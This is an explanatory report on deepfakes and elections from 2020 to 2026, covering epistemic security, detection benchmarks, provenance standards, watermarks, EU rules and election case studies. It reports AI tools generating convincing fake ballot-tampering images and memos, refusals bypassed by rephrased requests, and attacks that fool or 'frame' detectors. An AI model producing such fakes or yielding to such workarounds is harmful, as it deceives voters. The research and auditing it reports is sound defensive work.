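# Deepfakes and Democratic Decisions: Threats, Defences and Election Evidence, 2020 to 2026

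## The 2020 epistemic security report and the fear of convincing fakes

A deepfake is a synthetic recording or image that realistically shows a person saying or doing something they did not. Deepfakes are one kind of synthetic media, which includes any audio, image, video or text that AI has generated or substantially altered. Around 2018, lawyers and philosophers began to write about deepfakes as a danger to democracy. They feared both that voters would believe fabricated recordings and that voters would stop believing genuine ones. In October 2020 the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, published a report that treated such dangers as a matter of epistemic security, meaning a society's ability to protect the processes by which people produce, distribute, acquire and assess reliable information.

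### Recordings as evidence

In an election, people make a decision together, mostly about events that few of them saw. Voters who cannot agree on whether a minister took a bribe cannot move on to debating whether the minister should leave office. Similarly, the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a partner in the 2020 report, observed during the COVID-19 pandemic that people are less likely to act together when they do not share a belief about what the crisis is or whether a proposed response works.

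Voters learn most of what they know about public life from the testimony of credible people. In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, the philosopher Regina Rini (2020) argued that audio and video recordings keep this testimony honest. Sometimes a recording exposes a lie. Richard Nixon denied any foreknowledge of the Watergate cover-up for months, until a tape from June 1972 revealed that he had ordered the CIA to interfere in the FBI's inquiry. He resigned within weeks. In 2018 Junichi Fukuda, a senior official in Japan's Finance Ministry, denied sexually harassing a reporter, but she had recorded the interview. Fukuda replied that he could not tell whether the voice was his, since he heard his own voice only through his body. The public did not believe him, and he had to resign. Rini considers the effect on people who are never caught more important. Anyone who speaks about a public event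 knows that a phone or security camera may have recorded it, which gives even dishonest people a reason to be truthful and careful.

Recordings were never infallible. Rini cites a journalist's account that the investigators of John F. Kennedy's assassination went wrong because they assumed the Zapruder film, a bystander's footage of the shooting, covered every shot. But when people disputed a recording, they usually argued over what it meant and seldom over whether the scene had taken place.

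### Deepfakes by 2020 and the liar's dividend

By 2020 the typical deepfake was a face swap. A program learned a model of one person's face from a large set of real images, then laid that face over somebody else's in existing footage. A more powerful technique, the generative adversarial network, uses two neural networks. One produces samples that imitate real data, and the other rates how realistic they are, which guides the next attempt. A free tool called FakeApp let anyone with a decent home computer swap faces, and researchers had demonstrated software that let a user change what a speaker said by typing new words into the transcript. Most deepfakes had nothing to do with elections. Of the roughly 15,000 that the security firm Deeptrace found online in summer 2019, 96% were pornography.

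In *Deep Fakes*, the legal scholars Chesney and Citron (2019) explained the political danger of deepfakes, starting with an example from 2018. Someone had doctored a picture of Emma González, a survivor of the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, so that González seemed to be tearing up the US Constitution instead of a shooting target. Many people believed it, but the harm was limited because the genuine picture was already in circulation, journalists were watching the story closely, and the fake was poor. Chesney and Citron then asked readers to imagine a convincing video of a candidate making an inflammatory statement, released the day before an election. Reporters would have no original to compare it with and almost no time to look for one.

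They predicted that well-timed fakes were "bound to tip an outcome sooner or later". Their evidence on how falsehoods spread included a study of 126,000 news stories on Twitter, in which users were 70% more likely to retweet false stories than true ones. But this evidence concerned ordinary false news, and it measured sharing rather than effects on votes. Some commentators confidently expected a deepfake to upset the 2020 US election, but none did.

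Chesney and Citron also described the liar's dividend, the advantage a person gains by dismissing a genuine recording or report as fake. This harm requires no actual fake, only public awareness that convincing fakes are possible. The dividend therefore grows as public education about deepfakes succeeds, and people who already want to disbelieve an accusation get a respectable excuse for doing so. Fukuda tried a similar denial in 2018 and lost his job. Chesney and Citron expected such denials to become more credible, and researchers later tested this prediction in experiments.

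### The Turing Institute report

*Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* (2020), by Elizabeth Seger, Shahar Avin, Gavin Pearson, Mark Briers, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Helena Bacon, approached the subject through crisis planning. The report was a collaboration between CSER, the Turing Institute and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), a research arm of the UK's Ministry of Defence. It defines an epistemically secure society as one that can be counted on to fend off threats to the processes by which its members produce, distribute, acquire and assess reliable information. Because the definition concerns processes, a society can meet it even if many of its citizens hold false beliefs, provided that the means of finding and correcting errors still work. By the same standard, a deepfake that fools a million people for an afternoon may do less damage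 than one that persuades them to ignore video evidence from then on.

Deepfakes seem to be a small part of the report, since neither its abstract nor CSER's summary mentions them. The technologies CSER names are natural language processing systems and the algorithms that recommend content on social media. *The greatest security threat of the post-truth age* (2022), a later article in The Star by one of the report's authors, makes the link to deepfakes explicit with the example of a political campaign that fabricates incriminating footage of rival candidates. It adds that people judge honesty partly by voice and body language, and that synthetic speech and video lack the small tics that give a liar away.

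The authors' method was the workshop. Organisers from CSER and Dstl, together with professionals who worked on information, technology or crisis response, invented six crises and worked through them:

- a global health crisis
- character assassination
- a state fake news campaign
- economic collapse
- xenophobic ethnic cleansing
- "epistemic babble", in which the general population loses the ability to tell truth from fiction

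For each, the organisers and participants listed the actors and interest groups, looked for weak points in how information travelled, and asked how someone might exploit them and what might help. CSER published the map for the global health crisis, which shows adversaries in red, the groups trying to contain the crisis in blue, and the general public and other interested groups, such as people affected by the disease, in green. It traces how red and blue actors interfere with one another and how both influence the green. Yellow marks the places where an intervention might help. Because the map shows the weaknesses of both adversaries and defenders, a planner can use it to look for ways to disrupt a campaign of lies or protect a health authority from one.

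A map of this kind can show how a forged recording might turn the public against a vaccine, but it cannot estimate how often that would happen or how many people would be fooled. The think tank Demos and the Turing Institute's security centre, CETaS, used the approach again for Seger's *Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience* (2026). The same team's Tech Policy Press article, *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security*, credits similar earlier exercises with anticipating communication failures during COVID-19.

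Three of the six crises bear most directly on synthetic media. Character assassination is the obvious use for a deepfake, since a recording of the victim's own voice or face is more damaging than a stranger's accusation. A state running a fake news campaign also has money, patience and the ability to choose when to release its material. Chesney and Citron's example is the leak of documents from Emmanuel Macron's presidential campaign in France, which they attribute to Russia. It failed partly because the leakers had altered some documents clumsily and released them early enough for Macron's team and the press to expose the flaws. If the liar's dividend grows without limit, the result is epistemic babble, in which information is plentiful but nobody can tell whether any of it is reliable. According to the article in The Star, cooperation in the next pandemic then becomes impossible.

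Four themes recur across the report's scenarios. First, adversaries, who mislead on purpose, and blunderers, who do it by accident or with good intentions, can interfere with decisions more easily than before. Second, people have more information than they can attend to, and publishers sacrifice accuracy to get their attention. Third, insular communities form quickly, persist, and reject claims that contradict their views. Fourth, the technologies that produce and spread information also make it harder to judge whether a source deserves trust. Deepfakes fit best under this fourth theme.

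The report makes seven recommendations. Three are to deter people from spreading falsehoods, help people recognise trustworthy sources, and give extra prominence to reliable information that bears on a decision. CSER suggests penalties for knowingly spreading false information, fines for organisations that skip minimum fact-checking, and certificates for sources that do all they practicably can to distribute well-founded information. Two more are meant to provide earlier warning, by monitoring information systems in tense periods and by mapping and "red-teaming", in which analysts plan an attack as an adversary would. The last two are for governments to build working relationships with a wide range of experts before a crisis, and to invest in research groups and networks that cross disciplines.

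None of the seven proposals includes software that can spot a fake. The penalties would be the hardest to enact in some democracies. Chesney and Citron considered a ban on deepfakes that applied only where prosecutors could prove intent to deceive and serious harm, and concluded that even this would discourage legitimate speech.

### Why one fix per threat can backfire

Seger and colleagues warn against treating epistemic threats as a "laundry list", with a narrow remedy for each. They argue that the threats interact and that a remedy for one can make another worse.

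A public warning about deepfakes can make voters worse at judging which clips are genuine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 damaging clips of politicians are in circulation before an election, 90 genuine and 10 fake, and that a typical voter believes nine in ten of either kind. That voter accepts 9 fakes and rejects 9 genuine clips, making 18 mistakes. If a government warning about fake videos makes the voter more suspicious of every clip, so that they believe only seven in ten of either kind, they accept 7 fakes but reject 27 genuine clips, making 34 mistakes. With nine genuine clips for every fake, the warning reduces mistakes only if it lowers the rate of belief in fakes by more than nine times as much as it lowers the rate of belief in genuine clips.

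The calculation treats all mistakes as equal, but one fake on the eve of polling might matter more than a dozen genuine clips that voters doubt. Still, it shows how a campaign could reduce the number of people fooled by fakes, and so succeed by its own measure, yet leave voters worse informed. Politicians and soldiers were already exploiting the doubt. In the December 2022 article *Exploring epistemic security*, Seger pointed out that claims of fakery had been used to justify a coup in Gabon and to clear a cabinet minister in Malaysia.

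The objection to the laundry list holds up, at least for this example. A warning needs to be paired with a measure that helps voters tell real clips from fake ones, such as a quick way to find out who first published a video and whether a source they trust vouches for it. But the holistic approach gives a minister with a small budget little idea of where to start. CSER concedes that the report is unlikely to come close to a solution for the flood of misinformation that accompanied COVID-19.

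### The objection from social norms

In *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, Habgood-Coote (2023) argues that much of the alarm rested on a mistake about recordings. The paper came out more than two years after the Turing Institute report, but it responds to the fears of 2018 to 2020, especially Rini's. According to Rini, someone who watches a video learns what happened almost as an eyewitness does, without having to trust anybody. Rini fears that deepfakes force viewers to trust whoever made the video, and that video can then no longer act as an independent check on what people say.

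Habgood-Coote replies that viewers never had such independence. A person who reads a thermometer relies on the people who designed and maintained it, and a news viewer likewise relies on camera crews, editors and broadcasters to follow rules and to punish colleagues who break them. Deceptive deepfakes break those rules, and so do misleading cuts and false captions. More violations make video gradually less reliable but do not turn it into a different kind of evidence.

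The history of photography supports this. In 1869, after the trial of William Mumler, who sold double exposures as portraits with ghosts, a New York newspaper asked who could still trust a photograph. Two years later, Eugène Appert pasted the heads of Paris Communards onto actors' bodies and sold the results as pictures of real atrocities. In 1898, the editor of a photography magazine wrote, "Everybody 'fakes'". Newspaper photography later became trustworthy because press photographers built a professional identity around accuracy and turned "faker" into an insult, not because cameras improved. *Deepfakes and the History of Faked Photography*, a shorter statement of the case, uses the same reasoning to explain why the collapse of trust that seemed imminent in 2018 had not happened.

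If social norms limited fakery in the past, the remedies for deepfakes look different. Habgood-Coote proposes making "deepfake" a term of reproach, encouraging online communities to police fakes, removing the profit from deepfake pornography, and taking down the forums and free tools that teach people to make convincing videos. These steps might cost less and achieve more than detection software. They also direct attention to women and racial minorities, whom Habgood-Coote expects deepfakes to hurt most, and away from politicians, who can always answer a fake with counter-evidence.

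Part of Habgood-Coote's argument is now out of date. He was reassured by the poor quality of real examples, such as a 2022 video of Volodymyr Zelensky whose head sat off-centre on its neck, and by the skill and computing power that a good fake required. By January 2026 Seger was describing an era "riddled with hyperrealistic fake content". The case for norms doesn't require fakes to be poor, but norms must be enforced, which is harder now than it was in the newsrooms of 1900. An editor could sack a photographer who faked a picture, but the person behind an anonymous account can't be punished that way. Habgood-Coote's best modern precedent is the hashtag #YourSlipIsShowing, which Shafiqah Hudson and I'Nasah Crockett established in 2014 to expose Twitter accounts that falsely claimed to belong to Black people. It worked on accounts that stayed up long enough for others to notice them. Counter-evidence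 also takes time, and a candidate has very little time to respond if a fake appears the night before the vote.

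## Detection, signed provenance and watermarks: how they work and how they perform

A candidate who faces a fake on the eve of a vote needs a quick and credible way to expose it. Many people first hoped that detection, which means judging from the content itself whether it is synthetic, would provide one. As detectors kept failing on new fakes, support grew for provenance, a record of a file's origin and edits. Companies have also adopted watermarks, which are signals in the content, often too faint to notice, that software can read as a sign of AI origin.

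### Why detectors fail on new fakes

Most detectors are neural networks trained on examples to tell real media from fake. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues, 2026) reviews the cues they use. A single frame may show a seam where a swapped face meets the neck. Other flaws appear only across frames, such as slight shifts in the shape or lighting of a face. Generators also leave statistical patterns in the fine detail of an image, which software can measure but viewers would not see.

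These cues depend on the program that made the fake. A new generator leaves different traces, which were not in the training data of a detector trained on older fakes. Social networks also shrink and compress uploads, which removes some traces and adds others.

For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) gathered 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as possibly fake in 2024, either on social media or through TrueMedia.org, a free checking service open first to journalists and later to the public. The material came from 88 websites and included 52 languages. A team of seven traced items to their original sources where possible, looked for known signs of AI generation, and excluded items it could not classify as real or fake.

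Researchers usually score a detector by its AUC (area under the curve), the chance that it rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real item. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. Open-source detectors had scored close to 1 on older academic collections, but their AUC fell by an average of 50% on the new videos, 48% on the new audio and 45% on the new images. None scored above 0.58. Commercial detectors did better, as did open-source detectors that the researchers retrained on part of the new material, but neither group matched human forensic analysts.

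This test is harder than everyday use because people tend to submit clips that puzzle them. It may also overstate the accuracy of commercial audio detectors, because when sources could not settle whether a recording was genuine, the team labelled it fake only if it had audible signs of fakery and at least two commercial detectors classified it as fake.

The results are similar for political deepfakes. In *Fit for Purpose?*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on 232 images and 173 videos from a database of political deepfakes that had circulated on social media, mostly in the United States. The database includes genuine pictures that somebody had wrongly called fake. The best academic or government detector reached an AUC of about 0.75 on images and 0.74 on videos. Paid tools generally did better than free ones, though video remained difficult for most of them.

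### CivicBench and deliberate attacks

Neither of those collections tests what happens when an uploader deliberately tries to mislead the detector. *CivicBench* (Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues, November 2026) tests this for political video. The researchers gave the same 1,350 prompts to eight open video generators, which produced 10,800 clips of invented politicians at rallies, briefings, debates and similar events. They added 2,632 real clips from sources such as the US Senate, the State Department and the Kremlin.

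Even without an attack, published detectors trained on a general video collection scored between 0.448 and 0.781. The lowest scores are worse than guessing, partly because some detectors responded to a clip's frame rate. The researchers had set each detector's threshold in training to wrongly flag 5% of real clips, but the published detectors wrongly flagged 10.6% to 15.1% of real political clips.

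When the attacks changed each pixel's brightness by at most one step on a scale from 0 to 255, none of the six standard detectors flagged more than 4.5% of the generated clips. The same method can also alter a genuine recording so that detectors classify it as fake, which Cakiroglu and colleagues call framing. Four of the six detectors flagged nearly every real clip altered this way. Framing could add to the liar's dividend, because a politician who wanted to deny a genuine video could circulate a framed copy and cite the detector's result.

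A detector scores each clip and flags it if the score reaches a threshold. The *margin* is the distance between the score and the threshold, and the *reach* is the farthest an attack can move the score. According to the paper, a clip keeps its label only if the margin exceeds the reach. The reach grows almost in proportion to the permitted pixel change, so dividing a clip's margin by the reach at one step, the smallest possible change to a pixel, gives roughly the number of steps the clip can withstand. For STREAM, a detector that reads the compressed video file, the median for generated clips was 0.08 steps. For detectors built on an image model already trained on attacked pictures, it was between 5.3 and 8.4 steps.

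Cakiroglu and colleagues used such a model for their own detector, Tau-Anchor. It scored 0.941 on CivicBench and still caught 67% of the fakes after a two-step attack, while framing raised its false alarms from 8% to 14%. These are large improvements, but its AUC was only 0.715 on a separate collection of real official statements and generated fakes. Most of the attacks also require an attacker who knows the detector fully, although one needs only its scores.

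### What a flag is worth when fakes are rare

When fakes are rare, even an accurate detector can be wrong about most of the clips it flags. Suppose a platform checks 10,000 political clips, of which 100 are fake, with a detector that correctly classifies 95% of fake clips and 95% of real ones. It flags 95 of the 100 fakes but also 495 of the 9,900 real clips, so only 16% of its 590 flags are correct.

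Few detectors are that good. On CivicBench, with the false alarm rate held to 5%, Tau-Anchor caught 78% of the fakes and no published detector caught more than 39%. If a detector caught 39% of the fakes in this example, only about 7% of its flags would be correct. Even the detector that catches 95 fakes would have to wrongly flag fewer than one real clip in a hundred for half of its flags to be correct.

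If someone has already picked out suspicious clips, and half of the 10,000 are fake, the same 95% detector flags 4,750 fakes and 250 real clips, so 95% of its flags are correct. A detector is therefore much more useful to a fact-checker checking suspicious videos than to a platform that scans everything, provided it stays as accurate on those harder clips.

### Chatbots as fact-checkers and forgers

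Voters are more likely to have a chatbot at hand than a forensic tool. The Brennan Center for Justice, a US law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots and AI media tools between February and August 2026, before the midterm elections. Team member Abdiaziz Ahmed reported in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) that all six chatbots the team questioned in text refused to endorse false election claims, even under pressure, though they made some factual errors.

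They did much worse with pictures, video and sound. Every tool the team asked to make deceptive election content produced something convincing, such as a person stuffing a stack of mail ballots into a drop box, or a federal memo reporting millions of ineligible voters. When the team showed these fakes to chatbots and asked whether they were authentic, most answered wrongly, even about images they had made themselves. A chatbot does not retain every picture its users have requested, so unless its maker connects it to a tool that can read a hidden watermark, it can only go by how the picture looks.

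Some refusals were also easy to get round. Asked for a scene of ballot tampering, Runway, a video and image generator, replaced the ballots with ordinary mail, and Google's Gemini put the ballots back on request. When the team repeated its image prompts in October, ChatGPT answered with cartoons, though it had occasionally produced realistic fakes before. But Gemini had stopped adding a visible watermark, and Meta AI made a fake executive order on mail voting, with some garbled text, that it had refused to make in April.

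### How C2PA records a photograph's history

Specialists have become sceptical of detection. For *The Verification Crisis*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) asked 21 researchers, policymakers, executives and others in the second half of 2025 to rate five responses to AI disinformation. Detection came last, at about 3.4 out of 7, and the experts preferred provenance standards and regulation. The sample is small and mostly European, and the survey measures opinions rather than performance, but benchmark results support the low score.

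The main provenance standard, C2PA, is named after the industry group that produced it, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Its records are publicly known as Content Credentials. When a press photographer takes a picture of a minister accepting an envelope, for example, a camera that supports C2PA computes a *hash* of the image, a short string of characters that changes if anybody alters the picture. The camera puts the hash into a *manifest* with details such as the time and the type of device, then signs the manifest with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, but only somebody with the secret key can create it.

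At the newspaper, an editor crops and brightens the picture. The old hash no longer matches, so the editing program computes a new one, adds a second manifest that lists the changes, and signs it with its own key. The first manifest stays in the photograph's record. The newspaper uploads the picture to a social network, which will probably compress it. The network can keep the record and sign another manifest for the compressed copy, or it can discard the record.

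If the record survives, a viewer's software recomputes the hash and compares it with the one in the latest manifest. It also checks the signatures and whether each public key comes with a certificate from an issuer on a list of trusted ones.

A valid signature proves that someone with the signing key vouched for this record and that nobody has altered the file since. It does not prove that the minister took a bribe. The photographer might have hired an actor, pointed the camera at a deepfake on a screen, or written a false caption for an innocent picture. AI companies also sign their images, so a valid record may list the whole scene as computer-generated. Viewers still depend on the photographer and the newspaper, as Habgood-Coote argued they always have, but they can now check who vouched for the image.

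A missing provenance record does not show whether a picture is real or fake. Many cameras and phones never create a record, screenshots do not preserve it, and websites often strip it out. Lin and colleagues warn that if platforms adopt labels, users could come to trust anything unlabelled. Users could just as easily assume that unlabelled pictures are fake, which would hurt witnesses who have no newsroom or expensive camera.

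### Whether platforms show the record

In October 2025, Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, published an audit of five platforms that had promised to label AI content. Over three weeks, it posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. Only 169 posts, about a third, were correctly labelled. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators, and TikTok labelled only videos made with its in-app tool. Andy Parsons, who works on C2PA at Adobe, told Indicator that many platforms read the provenance records but sometimes don't show them to users, using them only internally.

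A second audit, in March 2026, used more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports that LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, labelling 67%. YouTube labelled about half, TikTok about a third, and Instagram 15 of 105 images. Every platform except Instagram had improved since October.

One problem is that companies record provenance in different ways. Meta is on C2PA's steering committee, but it did not seem to attach Content Credentials to images from its meta.ai site. According to *AI disclosure on social media*, an article from the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), Meta used an IPTC metadata field instead. Instagram recognised some of those images, while LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube recognised none.

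These audits tested whether platforms label AI images, and signed press photographs might fare better or worse. But the auditor made labelling easier than someone trying to deceive voters would, by using generators from companies that had promised to mark their output and by not trying to hide anything.

### Watermarks in images and text

A watermark is part of the picture, so unlike a signed record, it can survive a screenshot. It consists of many changes that are individually too small to see but add up to a detectable signal for anyone who knows the pattern. For example, a program might raise or lower each of a million pixels by one brightness step, following a secret random pattern. To look for the mark, it multiplies each pixel's difference from the average brightness by +1 or −1, according to the pattern, and adds up the results. The mark contributes 1,000,000 to the total. If pixels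 typically differ from the average by 50 steps, an unmarked picture gives a random total with a standard deviation of 50,000, so the mark shifts the total by 20 standard deviations.

Google's SynthID uses two neural networks instead of a fixed pattern. One adds a faint signal to the image and the other detects it. Google trains them together on altered copies so that the signal can survive common changes such as cropping and compression.

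Text can be watermarked because a language model often has several reasonable choices for its next word. In 2023, researchers at the University of Maryland proposed a simple scheme that uses a secret key and the preceding word to divide the vocabulary at random into a "green list" and the rest. The model then slightly favours the green words. A reader would not notice, but software with the key can count the green words in a passage.

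If the green list is half of the vocabulary, a 200-word passage by a human author should contain about 100 green words. Suppose the software finds 140. The standard deviation is √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7.07, so

z = (140 − 100) / 7.07 ≈ 5.7.

A count that high would occur by chance in roughly one in a hundred million passages. The test is much weaker on short texts. A 20-word post with the same proportion of green words has 14 where 10 would be expected, and about one in seventeen human-written posts of that length would score at least as high. Quotations and stock phrases are also hard to watermark because they leave the model little choice of words.

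Editing weakens watermarks. Paraphrasing replaces the green words, and enough changes to an image can make its watermark undetectable. Many open models add no watermark, and people who run such a model on their own computers control its code. This is partly why Cakiroglu and colleagues, who expect attackers to prefer open generators, chose them for CivicBench. A watermark is therefore good evidence that AI was involved, but a voter can conclude very little from a missing watermark or signed record.

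### What Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 50 makes some of these voluntary practices legal duties. It distinguishes *providers*, who develop an AI system and offer it under their own name, from *deployers*, who use one under their own authority. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain what each must do.

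Providers must make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious. They must also mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that software can read, and make a means of detection available, so a hidden mark that only the company can check does not satisfy the law. The methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. Providers may choose among watermarks, metadata and other techniques, and need not keep a full history of each file.

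Deployers must disclose deepfakes, though the rules are lighter for evidently artistic or satirical work. They must also disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. They must separately tell people about emotion recognition and biometric categorisation systems.

Two exclusions from the definition of a deployer matter for elections: people who use AI for a purely personal, non-professional activity, and platforms that merely carry other people's content. The Commission encourages platforms to preserve the marks, but Article 50 does not require them to, so it does little to fix the failures that Indicator found.

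The duties took effect on 2 August 2026, except that providers whose generative systems were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to meet the marking and detection duty. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added this extension when it amended the Act in July. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) traces the December date to a late compromise between the Commission's proposal of February 2027 and the European Parliament's of early November. The extension has expired, so all the duties now apply. Nobody has to go back and label a deepfake made before 2 August. Companies that break the rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (or lower, for small and medium-sized firms).

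California's AI Transparency Act also took effect on 2 August, without a similar delay, and requires large providers to offer free public detection tools. That month, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked for these tools at thirteen companies large enough to fall under the law. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports that seven did not appear to have one. Only one of the other six had a tool that recognised every test image from the company's own generator. When the Brennan Center repeated its recognition test after the law took effect, the chatbots still failed to spot AI-generated images.

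## What the elections of 2023 and 2024 showed

In 2024 AI companies could still choose whether to mark their output, and forecasts for the year's elections were bleak. The Atlantic Council (2024) noted that more than half of humanity lived in countries due to vote, and quoted a Washington Post headline from April: "AI deepfakes threaten to upend global elections. No one can stop them." In January the World Economic Forum had ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe short-term risk facing the world.

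For a deepfake to change the result of an election, people must see or hear it (exposure), believe it is real (belief), and then vote differently or stay at home because of it (vote choice). It can also do harm without changing any votes, if it makes people less willing to believe real recordings or trust the institutions that run elections (general trust). Exposure is the easiest to measure, though view counts are only a rough guide to it. Vote choice is the hardest, because nobody can observe how the same people would have voted without the deepfake.

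### The fake recording in Slovakia

Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election of 30 September 2023, a two-minute recording began to spread online. In it, Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, and Monika Tódová, an investigative journalist, seemed to discuss rigging the vote. Both quickly denied that it was authentic.

Kőváry Sólymos (2023), in *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax*, traced the clip's path. Someone created the file after 10 a.m. on 28 September. At 12:05 p.m. Štefan Harabin, a former justice minister, forwarded it to his Telegram channel, where more than 13,000 users saw it. At about 3 p.m. Peter Marček, a former member of parliament, posted it on Facebook, and his posts drew about 50,000 views. The police published a warning about AI fakes within about an hour. Fact-checkers at the news agency AFP knew of no affordable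 and reliable detector for AI audio, so they consulted experts and published their finding shortly before 10 p.m. Facebook flagged the clip that day. But Slovak law bars the media from discussing election developments just before a vote, which made a public rebuttal harder.

AFP's fact-checker put the total at more than 100,000 views. An analyst at Gerulata Technologies, a Slovak firm that tracks disinformation, estimated in The Times' *Was Slovakia election the first swung by deepfakes?* (2023) that hundreds of thousands of people had heard the clip. Nobody measured how many believed it. Tódová's impression was that her friends and readers recognised the clip as a deepfake, while supporters of Smer, the party of the pro-Russian former prime minister Robert Fico, thought it was real.

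Smer beat Progressive Slovakia by about 23% to 18%, although one exit poll, reported in Brussels Signal's *Slovak liberals and their EU allies went to bed with a dream* (2023), had put Progressive Slovakia ahead by 23.5% to 22%. The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election* (2023) said that an altered video "swung" the vote, and other commentators pointed to the exit polls. But exit polls question people who have already voted, so any votes the clip changed would have shown up in the poll as well as in the count. The gap between the two is therefore evidence of a polling error. *Beyond the deepfake hype* (De Nadal and Jančárik, 2024) suggests that distrustful Fico supporters refused to talk to pollsters. A vice-president of Progressive Slovakia gave The Times the same explanation, and said that, by the party's own analysis, it had done better than Smer among voters who decided in the last days.

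The size of the lead is another reason for doubt. Just under three million people voted, according to Good Authority's *The 2023 Slovak elections will likely impact Slovakia*, so Smer led by nearly 150,000 votes. To produce that lead by persuasion alone, the clip would have had to move about 75,000 people from Progressive Slovakia to Smer. If AFP's figure of 100,000 views is right, that is three people for every four views. If the true figure is three times that, it is one person for every four views. Many of the views also came from Telegram channels that already favoured Fico, where Šimečka had few votes to lose.

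The clip may instead have brought Šimečka's opponents out to vote. A Slovak fact-checker suggested this to The Times, and Afifi argues for it at length in *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation*, while calling the analysis speculative. To account for Fico's win alone, mobilisation would have had to add nearly 150,000 votes. It could have contributed, but there were many other causes. De Nadal and Jančárik list years of pro-Kremlin campaigning, fatigue with the war in Ukraine, and a government that only 18% of Slovaks trusted. More than half the population already believed false stories about election manipulation. The clip exploited that distrust, but no study shows how much difference it made.

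### The Biden robocall in New Hampshire

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, Democratic voters began to receive calls in what sounded like Joe Biden's voice. The message dismissed Republican tactics as "a bunch of malarkey" and told voters to save their vote for November, falsely implying that they could not vote in both elections. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had paid a New Orleans magician $150 for the recording. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* reports that the magician said it took 20 minutes and cost $1 to make. According to Engadget's *FCC fines political consultant $6 million for deepfake robocalls*, the caller ID falsely identified the caller as a former chairwoman of the state's Democratic Party.

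The state's attorney general announced an investigation the next day, according to the New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Steven Kramer Charged with Voter Suppression Over AI-Generated President Biden Robocalls* (2024). In February the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telecommunications, voted to apply existing robocall law to AI voices. The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) fined Kramer $6 million that September for falsifying the caller ID. Lingo Telecom, which had transmitted the calls, settled for $1 million.

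In June 2025 a jury acquitted Kramer on all 22 criminal counts (Ramer, 2025, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*). Kramer had testified that he wanted to warn the country about AI. His lawyers argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll because the national party had not sanctioned it, and that the message did not name Biden or impersonate a declared candidate.

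The League of Women Voters and three voters who had received the call also sued Kramer, under a lower standard of proof. He never responded, so the court took their factual allegations as true. The *Report and Recommendation* (2025) from the US District Court for the District of New Hampshire proposed $7,500 for each voter, and in November 2025 a judge ordered Kramer to pay the total of $22,500. Kramer told reporters he would not pay the voters or the FCC, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

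The FCC found that Kramer caused nearly 10,000 calls, which limits how many people could have been directly exposed. There is little evidence on whether the calls affected belief or turnout. All three voters in the lawsuit realised that the caller was not Biden and voted, but people who sue over a fake are not a typical sample. Biden, who was not on the ballot, won on write-in votes. The clearest harm in the court's account was to the League, which diverted staff and money to assure people that voting in the primary would not affect their vote in November.

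### Synthetic endorsements in India

India voted in stages between 19 April and 1 June 2024. In April, clips circulated in which the film stars Aamir Khan and Ranveer Singh appeared to criticise Prime Minister Narendra Modi and endorse the opposition Congress party. Reuters counted more than half a million views in about a week. Both actors disowned the clips, and the police opened investigations. Modi's party later lost its outright majority, though he stayed in office with coalition partners. No study has linked the result to the clips.

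Parties in Tamil Nadu also used deepfakes of dead politicians as endorsements. The governing party showed a video of its former leader M. Karunanidhi, who died in 2018, praising the leadership of his son, the state's chief minister. A rival party released a message in the voice of J. Jayalalithaa, who died in 2016. Audiences knew both politicians were dead, so the recordings could appeal to old loyalties without persuading anyone that they were genuine. Counting the people who were deceived would therefore not capture any influence the recordings had.

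*Generative Propaganda* (2025) finds that many Indian influencers, political consultants and other creators make their use of AI obvious, or use it to promote a candidate rather than attack one, to limit legal and reputational risks. Carr and Köhler (2024) judged in *AI-pocalypse Now?* that campaigns in India, Pakistan and Indonesia used AI more heavily than those in the United States or Taiwan, but that AI disinformation was rarer and less effective worldwide than most people had expected.

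### Counting the fakes

The Turing Institute's CETaS monitored campaigns through 2024 and identified 16 viral AI-generated fakes in the UK general election and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections* reports that CETaS found no evidence that AI-enabled disinformation had measurably altered a result in places including the UK, the EU, Taiwan and India. In the US presidential campaign, CETaS found "far higher – albeit still relatively moderate – volumes". The news site DIGIT reported that the American cases included bot farms that imitated voters and AI content that undermined candidates, but the researchers again found no measurable effect on the result.

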